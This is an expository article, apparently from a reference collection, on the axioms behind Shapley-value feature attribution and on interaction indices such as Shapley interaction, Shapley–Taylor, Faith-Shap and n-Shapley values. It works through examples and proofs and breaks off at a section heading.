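# Alternative axiom systems for feature attribution and interaction explanations

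## The Shapley axioms and where they stop working

A feature attribution method takes a single prediction of a machine-learning model and assigns each input feature a number, called its attribution, for its share of that prediction. Suppose a bank's model scores a loan applicant at 0.8, while the average applicant scores 0.5. The method might divide the 0.3 difference into 0.25 for income, 0.15 for a long credit history and −0.1 for existing debt. The best-known way to compute such numbers is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee brought it into wide use in machine learning with SHAP, which they published in 2017.

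The Shapley value has many alternatives, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite experiments with six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The Shapley value stands out because Shapley proved that it is the only rule that satisfies a few axioms, or properties that a fair division should have. His theorem covers less than its users tend to assume, because it starts from a game that someone has to supply and applies only to scores for single features.

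### From a prediction to a game

In cooperative game theory, a game is a function v that assigns each subset S of the players a number v(S), the amount those players can earn together. To explain a model f at an input x, let the features be the players and the value function v(S) be the model's output when only the features in S are known.

Most models need a complete input, so someone must choose replacement values for the features outside S. These can come from a fixed reference input, or baseline, such as an all-black image. More often, people average over data in one of two ways.

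- **Marginal averaging**: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]. Take every row of the data, overwrite the features in S with their values from x, run the model on the edited rows and average the outputs. (Some papers call this "interventional", for a causal reason that belongs with causal Shapley values.)
- **Conditional averaging**: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]. Keep only the rows that already agree with x on the features in S, and average the model's outputs over those.

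When the features are independent the two agree. When they are correlated the results can differ a lot, as Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show with a model that has two yes-or-no features. A moving company screens applicants by whether they are male and whether they lift well. Half the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not; there are no women who lift well. The model recommends every man (score 1) and no woman (score 0), and ignores lifting altogether. For an applicant who is male and lifts well, the two games are:

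| Known features | v, marginal | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| male | 1 | 1 |
| lifts well | 0.9 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The games differ in one cell, where conditional averaging over the good lifters gives 1 because everyone in the data who lifts well is a man. With two players, the Shapley value credits each feature with what it adds to v, averaged over the two orders in which the features can be revealed. Being male gets 0.10 and lifting gets 0 under marginal averaging, while each gets 0.05 under conditional averaging. Conditional averaging therefore makes a model that hires purely on sex appear to give lifting equal weight.

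Marginal averaging can also give oddly different attributions to features that a model treats the same way. Merrick and Taly's second model recommends only men who lift well, so it treats being male and lifting well identically. Marginal averaging still gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting, because 90% of applicants are men and only half lift well.

Neither result violates an axiom, because the axioms apply to v and the objections concern f. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) make this point in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, and say that the variety of possible games leaves the uniqueness result "meaningless". They trained a sparse linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of its ten features, yet conditional averaging gave the other seven non-zero attributions. They also found that conditional averaging over raw training data fails when features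 are continuous. If no other patient shares any of this patient's exact values, fixing even one feature leaves a single row. The first feature fixed then receives the whole difference and the rest receive nothing, so averaging over the orders gives all ten features equal attributions. The conditional version therefore requires smoothing the data or estimating the conditional distributions.

The objection to marginal averaging is that it runs the model on inputs that could not exist. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of a model with age and possession of a driving licence among its features: overwrite one of the two and some rows become licensed drivers under 16. The model has never met such people and its output for them may be arbitrary. Rozenfeld still prefers the marginal version. For a linear model β1·X1 + β2·X2, with standardised features whose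 correlation is ρ, conditional averaging gives the first feature

φ(1) = β1·x1 + (ρ/2)·(β2·x1 − β1·x2).

When β1 is zero, the model ignores the first feature, but the feature still receives an attribution of ρ·β2·x1/2. Rozenfeld regards this as mistaking correlation for causation, which is an error of principle, whereas bad extrapolation is a practical defect that can be partly repaired.

Practitioners have not agreed on one form either. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional form as the standard one, while Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree-based models, default to the marginal form. Gnasso works on the conditional form but says that the choice is "not a settled matter", since the two answer different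 questions. That seems right for the moving company. If you learn that an applicant lifts well, you can infer that the model will recommend him, so 0.05 is a sensible answer for someone who wants to know which facts are informative about the model's output, but a wrong one for an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses lifting. Axioms about v cannot settle the choice, because it depends on which question someone wants answered.

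### The four axioms and the formula

From here on, take v as given. Write N for the set of all d features, and φ(i) for the attribution to feature i. The axioms are:

- **Efficiency**: the attributions sum to v(N) − v(∅), the output with all features minus the output with none. Papers on neural networks often call this completeness.
- **Linearity**: the attribution for a weighted sum of games is the same weighted sum of their attributions.
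- **Symmetry**: two features that add the same amount to every subset get equal attributions.
- **Null player** (or dummy): a feature that never changes v gets zero.

To compute the Shapley value, put the features in a random order and add them one at a time. When feature i arrives, note the change in v, which economists call its marginal contribution (a different use of "marginal" from the one above). Then φ(i) is the average of that change over all d! orderings. Many orderings put the same set S ahead of i, and grouping them gives the usual formula:

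φ(i) = Σ over S not containing i of [ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The fraction is just the probability that exactly the members of S come before i.

The list of axioms varies slightly between authors. Shapley's own version, reproduced in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, had three axioms, the first of which combined efficiency with null player. For SHAP, Lundberg and Lee kept efficiency under the name "local accuracy", gave zero to features missing from the input, and replaced linearity with "consistency". Consistency means that if a feature's marginal contribution to every subset is at least as large in one model as in another, its attribution must be at least as large too. They also claimed that consistency implies symmetry, so symmetry need not be an axiom. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives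 a counterexample and shows that uniqueness does require symmetry. One way to break symmetry while keeping the other axioms is to use the same ordering of the features for every model and give each feature its marginal contribution in that ordering. These attributions have the right total and satisfy consistency, but they depend on the features' positions in the ordering.

### Why only one rule satisfies all four

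The uniqueness proof is short, and later proofs for rival rules reuse its parts. It begins with unanimity games, the simplest games in which features work together. For a non-empty set T of features, the unanimity game u_T is worth 1 when every member of T is present and 0 otherwise.

The axioms determine every feature's attribution in a unanimity game. A feature outside T never changes the game's value, so it gets zero by the null player axiom. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts by symmetry. These amounts sum to 1 by efficiency, so each member gets 1/|T|.

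Next, one can write any game as a constant plus a weighted sum of unanimity games:

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ a(T)·u_T(S), summed over the non-empty sets T.

The weight a(T) is the Möbius coefficient of T, and an alternating sum gives it:

a(T) = Σ over S ⊆ T of (−1)^(|T| − |S|) · v(S).

For one feature, the coefficient is v({i}) − v(∅), what the feature adds by itself. For two, it is v({i,j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅), what the pair adds beyond the two separate effects. For a larger set, it is what the set adds beyond the effects of its smaller subsets. The decomposition is unique because the unanimity games form a basis for the games with v(∅) = 0.

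Linearity then carries the result from unanimity games to every game. The constant v(∅) contributes nothing, since every feature is a null player in a constant game, and what remains is

φ(i) = Σ over T containing i of a(T)/|T|.

The average over orderings gives the same result, because in u_T the whole payoff of 1 goes to the member of T that arrives last, and each member is equally likely to be last in a random ordering.

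In the second formula, the Shapley value splits each joint effect a(T) equally among the features in T and adds each feature's share to its total. The total therefore doesn't show how much came from the feature alone and how much came from its interactions with other features.

### An example with a hidden three-way term

A small model makes the loss concrete. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, use a function of three features, each either present (1) or absent (0):

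F = x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1·x2·x3.

An absent feature is set to 0 here, so there is no dispute about how to fill it in. With c = 6, F equals 0 with no features, 1 with any one, 2 with any two and 9 with all three. The Möbius coefficients can be read off the formula or computed as alternating sums. Each single feature has coefficient 1. Each pair has 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The triple has 9 − (2 + 2 + 2) + (1 + 1 + 1) − 0 = 6.

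Each feature's Shapley value is therefore 1 + c/3 = 1 + 6/3 = 3. Averaging over orderings gives the same value. A feature adds 1 if it arrives first or second and 7 if it arrives last, and the average of 1, 1 and 7 is 3.

Two other models differ in their interactions. The model G = 3·x1 + 3·x2 + 3·x3 has none, and H = x1 + x2 + x3 + 2·(x1·x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x3) has interactions only between pairs.

| Model | 0 present | 1 present | 2 present | 3 present | Shapley value of each feature |
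|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (three-way term) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| G (no interaction) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| H (pairs only) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 3 |

All three have the attributions 3, 3, 3. Deleting a feature from the full input lowers G by 3, as the attribution would suggest, but lowers H by 5 and F by 7. A negative c can be worse. With c = −3, every attribution in F is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for a feature the model never uses, although each feature adds 1 when it is the only one present.

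These problems arise because three numbers cannot describe a game with seven independent coefficients, not because the proof is flawed. The obvious remedy is to report more numbers.

### Scoring sets of features

People who explain models often also want scores for interactions between features. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a model that judges whether a film review is favourable. The meaning of "not good" comes from the two words together, so if a tool finds no interaction between them, something is probably wrong with the model.

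The basic measure of joint effect is the discrete derivative. For two features i and j, and a set T that contains neither, it is

Δ_ij v(T) = v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

This is the amount by which the arrival of j changes the marginal contribution of i. A positive value means that the two reinforce each other when T is present, and a negative value means that they partly substitute for each other. For a larger set S one repeats the step, taking the difference of a difference, which comes to

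Δ_S v(T) = Σ over L ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(T ∪ L).

At T = ∅ this is the Möbius coefficient a(S) again.

In F, the discrete derivative of features 1 and 2 is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 when feature 3 is absent and 9 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 6 when it is present. In both cases, it is 0 in G and 2 in H. So discrete derivatives do distinguish the three models. But in F the pair has two different values, and anyone who wants a single score for it has to decide how to combine 0 and 6.

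An interaction index is a rule for making such decisions. It scores single features and sets of features up to a maximum size, which Dhamdhere and colleagues call the order of explanation. Order 1 is ordinary attribution, and order 2 adds all the pairs, which raises the number of scores for 20 features from 20 to 210.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, set out how the four axioms extend to sets:

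- **Interaction linearity**: the scores for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- **Interaction symmetry**: if i and j add the same amount to every subset, then exchanging i for j in a scored set leaves its score unchanged.
- **Interaction null player**: if a feature never changes v, every set that contains it scores zero.
- **Interaction efficiency**: the scores of all the scored sets, single features included, sum to v(N) − v(∅).

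Dhamdhere and colleagues use a stricter version of the third axiom, which also covers a feature that adds the same amount to every subset. That feature's own score must equal that amount, and every larger set containing it must score zero. The argument below holds under either version.

### Where uniqueness fails

Take the unanimity game on {1,2,3} with no other features, and score it at order 2. There are six sets to score, three single features and three pairs. By symmetry all the single features get the same score, p, and all the pairs get the same score, q. Null player has nothing to act on, because all three features matter. Efficiency gives 3p + 3q = 1, or p + q = 1/3, and the axioms have nothing further to add. Here are four of the infinitely many solutions:

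| Each single feature (p) | Each pair (q) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | Shapley values, with every pair set to zero |
| 1/6 | 1/6 | equal shares for all six sets |
| 0 | 1/3 | Shapley–Taylor index |
| −1/6 | 1/2 | Faith-Shap index |

The last two are serious proposals, from Dhamdhere and colleagues and from Tsai and colleagues. The first is hardly a serious interaction index, since it assigns zero to every interaction, but it satisfies all four axioms on every game.

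Other games do not rule out any of these. For each T, we can divide u_T among the subsets of T with one or two members in any way, as long as the shares sum to 1 and depend only on the sizes of the sets. We then extend the rule to all games by linearity, as in Shapley's proof. If a feature is a null player, every Möbius coefficient that involves it is zero, so its scores are zero, as required. Symmetry and efficiency also carry over to all games. Each choice of shares therefore gives a complete index that satisfies every axiom.

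Order 2 differs from order 1 because it has more unknowns than equations. Symmetry relates sets of the same size but not sets of different sizes. At order 1, each unanimity game therefore has one unknown, which the efficiency equation fixes. At order 2, each game has two unknowns if T has at least two members, but efficiency is still the only equation.

The freedom is large enough to change how one interprets a model. On F, each single feature gets 1 + 6p and each pair gets 6q, so the four rows of the table give 3 and 0, 2 and 1, 1 and 2, and 0 and 3. The scores sum to 9 in every row. Under the first row, F looks like three strong features that do not interact, while under the last, all the credit goes to the pairs. F has no two-way terms, so every non-zero pair score is a share of the three-way term, which the index reassigns to pairs because it cannot report three-way scores.

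### Ways to respond

The direct response is to add a requirement that picks out one solution. The Shapley interaction index adds a rule for deriving the score of a pair from the scores of single features, but it gives up interaction efficiency. The Shapley–Taylor index adds a rule for sharing out a unanimity game, and Faith-Shap requires the scores to reproduce v as closely as possible. Joint Shapley values and synergy functions come from other requirements of this kind.

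Other researchers still attribute to single features but question whether all four axioms should apply. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) argues that the axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models. For instance, a user may not want to treat two features alike if one causes the other. Dropping symmetry allows any probability weights on the orderings, which gives the random-order values. Dropping efficiency but keeping symmetry gives the semivalues, which average marginal contributions using weights that depend only on subset size. The best known of these is the Banzhaf value, which weights all subsets equally. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) places both families among the probabilistic values, which are weighted averages of marginal contributions that satisfy linearity and null player. *Unifying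 Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that the Shapley value is the only rule in both families.

Other methods keep the axioms and change the value function v. Causal Shapley values compute v(S) by filling in the missing features according to a causal model of how the features influence one another. Distributional variants make v random, so a feature's contribution becomes a probability distribution or an average over possible datasets.

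The last response aims to reduce computation. An exact Shapley value needs v for all 2^d subsets, which is over a million for 20 features, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about that number of features. Most users sample orderings and accept some error. ESENSC instead changes the rule to use only a few subsets, and has its own axioms to justify which ones it uses.

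## The Shapley interaction and Shapley–Taylor indices

In the three-way model F with c = 6, features 1 and 2 have a joint effect of 0 when feature 3 is absent and 6 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index gives the pair a score of 3 and the Shapley–Taylor index gives it 2, because they average these two effects with different weights. Each index is the only one that satisfies its own list of axioms. Both lists include linearity, symmetry and null player, but their remaining axioms differ.

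### The recursive axiom

The Shapley interaction index is much older than the Shapley–Taylor index. Dhamdhere and colleagues trace its pairwise version to the game theorist Guillermo Owen in 1972. Grabisch and Roubens (1999) extended it to sets of any size and supplied the axioms in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*.

They start from a merger. Suppose players i and j agree to act as a single player, [ij]. Grabisch and Roubens reason that the merged player should be worth what i is worth when j is absent, plus what j is worth when i is absent, plus an amount for the interaction between them. Rearranging gives

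I({i,j}) = φ([ij]) − φ(i without j) − φ(j without i).

When features 1 and 2 of F merge, the merged player adds 2 if it arrives before feature 3 and 8 if it arrives after, so its Shapley value is 5. Features 1 and 2 each have a Shapley value of 1 when the other is absent. The interaction score is therefore 5 − 1 − 1 = 3.

Grabisch and Roubens extend this to larger sets in two ways and prove that, given their other axioms, the two are equivalent. The simpler one to state is this:

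- **Recursive axiom**: for any set S of two or more features and any j in S, the score of S equals the score of S∖{j} when j is always present, minus the score of S∖{j} when j is always absent.

In symbols,

I(S; v) = I(S∖{j}; v⁺) − I(S∖{j}; v⁻),

where v⁺ and v⁻ are games on the features other than j, with v⁺(T) = v(T ∪ {j}) − v({j}) and v⁻(T) = v(T). For a pair, the score is the rise in i's Shapley value when j goes from permanently absent to permanently present. In F, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 4 when feature 2 is always present and 1 when it is always absent, so the difference is again 3.

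The uniqueness proof narrows the possibilities in three steps. Linearity and the null player axiom (in its stricter version) leave only weighted sums of the discrete derivatives Δ_S v(T), taken over the sets T that contain no member of S. Symmetry makes the weights depend only on the sizes of S and T. The recursive axiom then ties the weights for a set of size s among d features to the weights for a single feature among d − s + 1 features, which is the number of players left once S has merged into one. So anyone who chooses a value for single features has chosen the whole index. Starting from the Shapley value, the result is

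I(S) = Σ over T ⊆ N∖S of [ |T|!·(d − |T| − |S|)! / (d − |S| + 1)! ] · Δ_S v(T).

Random orderings give the same weights. Fuse S into one player, shuffle the players, and evaluate Δ_S at the set of features ahead of the fused player. In F, feature 3 is ahead of the fused pair half the time, and the average of 0 and 6 is 3. In terms of Möbius coefficients the formula is shorter:

I(S) = Σ over T containing S of a(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1).

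The same axioms lead to the Banzhaf interaction index if we start instead from the Banzhaf value, which weights all subsets equally. This index averages Δ_S v(T) over all T, with each T weighted 1/2^(d − |S|). In Möbius form, S receives a(T)/2^(|T| − |S|) from each larger term a(T). The two indices agree on the pairs in F because only one feature lies outside each pair. They differ widely in larger games. In a unanimity game on ten features, for example, each pair scores 1/9 under the Shapley interaction index and 1/256 under the Banzhaf interaction index.

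Tsai and colleagues object that the recursive axiom is less natural than Shapley's own axioms and serves mainly to guarantee uniqueness. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* reports the same criticism and replaces the axiom with reduced partnership consistency, which Fujimoto and colleagues published in 2006. A partnership is a set of players who change nothing until all of them are present. Reduced partnership consistency requires a partnership's score to equal the score of the single player formed by merging its members.

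That is easy to accept and leads to the same index. In the unanimity game u_T, every set S inside T is a partnership. Merging S leaves |T| − |S| + 1 players who must all be present, and the Shapley value divides the payoff of 1 equally among them. The merged player therefore gets 1/(|T| − |S| + 1), which is the weight in the Möbius formula. So even if the original axiom is artificial, that is a weak objection to the index. A more serious objection concerns the sum of the index's values.

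### Scores that add up to too much

The Shapley interaction index gives single features their Shapley values, which already sum to v(N) − v(∅), so interaction efficiency would require the scores of all larger sets to sum to zero. In general they don't. In F, each single feature and each pair has a score of 3, so the six scores sum to 18, although the output to be explained is 9.

The excess depends on the size of the interactions, so no fixed factor would correct it. In a unanimity game on t features, the single-feature indices sum to 1 and the pairwise indices sum to t/2. With ten features, the pairwise indices alone sum to five times the payoff.

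Whether interaction scores need to add up to the total depends on what they are for. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* points out that in game theory, the Shapley value already distributes the whole sum among the players, and the interaction scores are extra information about who works well with whom. But someone explaining a model may want to split its output into direct effects and interaction effects, and then the parts should add up to that output. A user who only wants to rank pairs by how strongly they interact can ignore the total.

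The usual repair takes the excess out of the single features. SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced for tree-based models, keep the pair scores and subtract half of each from the Shapley values of its two members:

Φ(i) = φ(i) − ½ · Σ over j ≠ i of I({i,j}).

In F this leaves each single feature with 3 − ½·(3 + 3) = 0, and the total is 0 + 9 = 9. For a general c, the Shapley value is 1 + c/3 and each pair scores c/2, so each single feature scores 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6. Dhamdhere and colleagues give 1 − c/3, which is an error because at c = 6 each feature would score −1 and the total would be 6 instead of 9. Their objection to the repaired scores still holds, but from c = 6 upwards instead of c = 3. At c = 12, each feature scores −1, although adding it to any subset raises the output by at least 1.

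Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extended the repair to any order n and called the results n-Shapley values. The construction starts from the Shapley values and raises the order one step at a time. At step n, each set of size n receives its Shapley interaction score. The score of each smaller set S is adjusted by adding the sum of the interaction scores of all size-n sets that contain S, multiplied by the Bernoulli number with index n − |S|. Bernoulli numbers are a standard sequence that begins 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, and they are the multipliers that keep the total correct at every step. For F at order 3, the triple gets 6, each pair gets 3 − ½·6 = 0, and each single feature gets 0 + (1/6)·6 = 1.

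Those are F's Möbius coefficients, and Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the n-Shapley values always equal them when n is the number of features. For smaller n, the values can be counterintuitive. At order 2, each single feature receives a share 1/t − 1/2 of every t-way term that includes it, which is negative from t = 3 on. In a unanimity game on ten features, each feature scores −0.4 and each pair 1/9. The features total −4 and the pairs total 5, so the scores sum to 1, but few readers would guess from them that the features all help.

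### When the choice of index makes no difference

Bordt and von Luxburg also identified when these indices give the same scores. A generalized additive model of order n is a sum of functions that each involve at most n features. For such a model, if the order of explanation is at least n, then n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap all give the Möbius coefficients. The indices differ only in how they treat interactions among more features than the order of explanation. The pairs-only model H has no such interactions at order 2, so all three indices give 1 to each single feature and 2 to each pair.

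The theorem holds when the value function uses marginal averaging, but with conditional averaging it requires independent features. When features are correlated, knowing two of them can change the expected value of a third by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. The game then contains interactions that the model lacks.

The theorem suggests raising the order until the scores stop changing. Bordt and von Luxburg tried this on a random forest that predicted income from ten features, and found that it relied on interactions among very many of them. Such interactions are also hard to estimate. They tested checkerboard functions, which consist of one pure interaction among k features, using between 100 and 1,000,000 samples to estimate v. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely. With seven features, they could detect the interaction reliably but couldn't measure it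 with any reasonable number of samples. With few samples, the estimates included lower-order effects that did not exist. Most users will therefore stop at order 2 or 3 and need a rule for assigning the higher-order terms that remain.

### The interaction distribution axiom

Dhamdhere and colleagues keep interaction efficiency and drop the recursive axiom. That brings back the freedom in how to divide a unanimity game, which they remove with a direct rule:

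- **Interaction distribution**: in the unanimity game on T, scored at order k, every proper subset of T with fewer than k members scores zero.

The aim is to keep the joint effect of several features out of the scores of smaller sets. For example, a three-way effect should add nothing to any single feature's score. Sets of exactly k features are exempt because an effect involving more than k features has no score of its own, so its value must be included in theirs.

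Dhamdhere and colleagues admit that this is one choice among several. Another is to apply the Shapley value a second time, to the Shapley values themselves. This method also satisfies the other axioms, but it gives single features and pairs equal shares of a unanimity game. With three features, each share is 1/6. They leave open which axiom would uniquely determine this method.

The Shapley–Taylor index of order k can be defined using random orderings of the features. For a set S with fewer than k members, the score is the Möbius coefficient Δ_S v(∅), which doesn't depend on the ordering. For a set with exactly k members, the score is the average over all orderings of Δ_S v(T), where T is the set of features that come before every member of S. When k = 1, this average is the Shapley value.

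For F at order 2, the Shapley–Taylor index gives each single feature a score of 1 − 0 = 1. For the pair {1,2}, feature 3 comes before both in one third of the orderings, so the score is (1/3)·6 = 2. The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as a single feature when ordering the features, so feature 3 comes before the pair in half of the orderings.

| Index, at order 2 on F | Each single feature | Each pair | Sum of all six |
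|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| n-Shapley | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1 | 2 | 9 |

(Faith-Shap also gives 0 and 3 here, but it parts from n-Shapley once a model has four-way terms.)

Grouping the orderings gives a closed form for the sets of size k:

I(S) = (k/d) · Σ over T ⊆ N∖S of Δ_S v(T) / C(d − 1, |T|),

where C(n, m), "n choose m", is the number of ways to choose m items from n. For the pair in F, this is (2/3)·(0/1 + 6/2) = 2.

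### Why the axioms leave one index

As in Shapley's proof, it is enough to determine the scores for the unanimity games u_T, and in each of these only subsets of T can have non-zero scores.

If T has fewer than k members, interaction distribution gives zero to all its proper subsets, so T itself gets the whole payoff of 1. If T has k members or more, its subsets with fewer than k members get zero. Its subsets with exactly k members are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, and efficiency makes those scores sum to 1. T has C(t, k) such subsets, where t is the size of T, so each gets 1/C(t, k). For example, each pair gets 1/3 when t = 3 and k = 2.

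We still have to show that the random orderings produce these scores. In the Shapley value, the whole payoff of u_T goes to the last member of T to arrive. Here it goes to the last k members as a group. All other members of T arrive before this group, so its discrete derivative is 1. For any other k-subset of T, at least one member of T outside the subset does not arrive before all of the subset's members, so the discrete derivative is 0. Each ordering therefore assigns a total of 1, and each k-subset of T is equally likely to receive it.

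The total is correct within every ordering, so it stays correct under any probability weights on the orderings. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* notes that this gives a family of unequal-weight versions of the index, just as random-order values generalise the Shapley value. It leaves open whether the family includes every index that averages discrete derivatives and satisfies interaction distribution and interaction efficiency.

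### The Taylor series

The second half of the name comes from a link to calculus. Include each feature i at random, independently, with probability x_i, and let w(x_1, …, x_d) be the expected value of v. Game theorists call w the multilinear extension of v. For F it is

w = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + 6·x_1·x_2·x_3.

Now set all the probabilities to a common value t, so that g(t) = w(t, …, t) = 3t + 6t³. As t runs from 0 to 1, g moves from v(∅) = 0 to v(N) = 9. A Taylor expansion around 0, stopped after the first-order term and completed with its exact remainder, is

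g(1) − g(0) = g′(0) + ∫ (1 − t)·g″(t) dt = 3 + 6,

with the integral taken from 0 to 1. The first-order term, 3, is the sum of the three single scores, and the remainder, 6, is the sum of the three pair scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove this in general. The Shapley–Taylor scores for sets smaller than k are the terms of the Taylor series up to order k − 1, and the scores for sets of size k are the pieces of the remainder:

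I(S) = ∫ k·(1 − t)^(k−1) · ∂_S w(t, …, t) dt,

where ∂_S w is the derivative of w with respect to every feature in S.

Grabisch and Roubens had already expressed their two indices through the same derivative, so all three can be compared directly. For the pair {1,2} in F, the derivative is 6·x_3, or 6t when all the probabilities are equal. The Shapley interaction index is its plain average over t, which is 3. The Banzhaf interaction index is its value at t = ½, also 3. The Shapley–Taylor index multiplies it by 2(1 − t) before averaging and gets 2. That factor gives more weight to small values of t, where few other features are present, so it discounts the interaction in F, which appears only when the third feature is present. At higher orders, the factor k·(1 − t)^(k−1) gives even more weight to nearly empty inputs.

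### Majority votes

Dhamdhere and colleagues' main argument against the Shapley interaction index uses majority games, in which v(S) is 1 if S contains at least half of the n features and 0 otherwise. With more than two features, the order-2 Shapley–Taylor index gives zero to every single feature and 2/(n(n − 1)) to every pair, while the Shapley interaction index gives zero to every pair. Dhamdhere and colleagues find this hard to accept for a game in which no feature has any value alone.

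Suppose a majority requires m features. When m − 2 others are present, adding both members of a pair completes the majority but adding either one alone does not, so the discrete derivative is +1. When m − 1 others are present, either member is enough and the second adds nothing, so the derivative is −1. At every other size it is 0. The Shapley interaction index gives all sizes equal weight, so the positive and negative terms cancel, which produces the zeros. The Shapley–Taylor index gives more weight to smaller groups, so its value is positive.

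Zero seems a defensible average for two features that complement each other in some situations and substitute for each other in others. The n-Shapley values at order 2 are then 1/n for each single feature and 0 for each pair, which describes the vote as n equal contributions with no interaction. Shapley–Taylor describes the same vote as pure interaction. Both descriptions are consistent with their axioms, but a user who saw only one would have an incomplete picture of the vote. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) raises a related limit of such indices, which measure the strength and sign of an interaction but do not distinguish features that substitute for each other from a feature that switches another on or off.

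The Shapley interaction index looks worse on larger sets. With three features, the triple scores −2, although the game's value stays between 0 and 1. The scores of all non-empty sets sum to −1 for three features, 2 for four, 7 for five, −8 for six and −33 for seven. This total keeps changing sign and grows in magnitude without limit, while the payoff stays at 1. With four features, each triple scores −1/2 and the quadruple scores 3. This contradicts the claim by Dhamdhere and colleagues that all scores for sets of two or more features have the same sign within one game, which they use to argue that the swings do not come from cancellation.

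A diverging total matters little to anyone who accepts that the scores are not shares of the output, because the scores were never meant to be added. It does show that users can't treat the raw scores as parts of a prediction or judge their size against the output. The n-Shapley values avoid a diverging total by construction, but their individual scores can still be strange.

### Tests on three models

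Dhamdhere and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical, and their tests on trained models are illustrations. They looked at pairwise interactions in all of these tests.

For the first, they took a convolutional neural network that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and removed a word by setting its internal representation to zero. They ran the index on 100 test sentences and picked out word pairs with large scores, expressed as a fraction of the total change in output. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction from the negation was 0.778. The word "both" before "inspiring" added 0.1. "A" and "crisp" at the start of a review scored 0.48, although "A" had almost no effect alone. A pair that included "terrific", in a sentence about an actor and director, scored −0.545. They guessed that the model discounts praise in the third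 person because reviewers usually write in the first, but they did not test this.

The second model was a random forest that predicted Boston house prices from 13 features. It was trained on 385 records and tested on 121, and a missing feature took its average value from the training data. Most of the influential pairs were substitutes. For example, when the predicted price was below average, the single features had negative scores and the pairs had positive ones, so two unfavorable feature values together lowered the prediction by less than the sum of their separate effects. Dhamdhere and colleagues attributed this to correlation between the features. Another possible cause is that a random forest averages prices from its training data, so it cannot predict a price below the lowest of them, and additional unfavorable values must eventually have less effect.

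The third was QANet, a neural network that answers a question by marking a passage in a paragraph, run on SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension dataset. Earlier work had tested whether such models ignore important words in the question. The pair scores also show which words in the paragraph the question words match. In one example, "percentage" in the question matched "percent" in the paragraph, and in another, "total touchdowns" matched its counterpart in the paragraph.

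Exact scores require computing v for every subset of words, so Dhamdhere and colleagues used a shortcut for the two language tasks. They first ran Integrated Gradients, which attributes a prediction to single features by adding up gradients between a baseline and the input. They then computed interactions only among the words with large attributions. This can miss words that interact strongly but have small attributions. For example, in F with c = −3, every Shapley value is zero, so a filter based on attributions would discard all three features.

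### Computing the scores

Sampling orderings is an alternative to a filter, but it is slow. The Shapley interaction index treats a pair as a single fused player, so an ordering is useful only for pairs that are adjacent in it. With 20 features, that is 19 of the 190 pairs. In *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) rewrote every index that satisfies linearity, symmetry and null player so that the score of a set S is a weighted sum of the values v(T) − v(∅). The weights depend only on the size of S, the size of T and the number of features they share, so one evaluation of v updates the scores of all sets. The estimates are unbiased, and for n-Shapley and Shapley–Taylor scores they sum to the same total regardless of the number of samples.

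Software has since made it easy to switch between the indices. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* describes shapiq, a library that computes all of them for any model and has an exact algorithm for tree-based models. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) reduces the number of model calls further. Its method fits a simpler regression model to a sample of subsets, extracts the interactions from the simpler model, and corrects them where necessary using estimates of the error. As an example, the paper uses 2,048 calls to explain SigLIP-2, a model that matches images with text. It lists data valuation, language modelling and tuning training settings among the current uses of interaction scores.

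The Shapley interaction index is thus still used despite the criticism of its total, partly because a repaired form is available. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), for instance, uses n-Shapley values to extend its method from single features to interactions, and cites their version of efficiency as an advantage.

### The price of Shapley–Taylor

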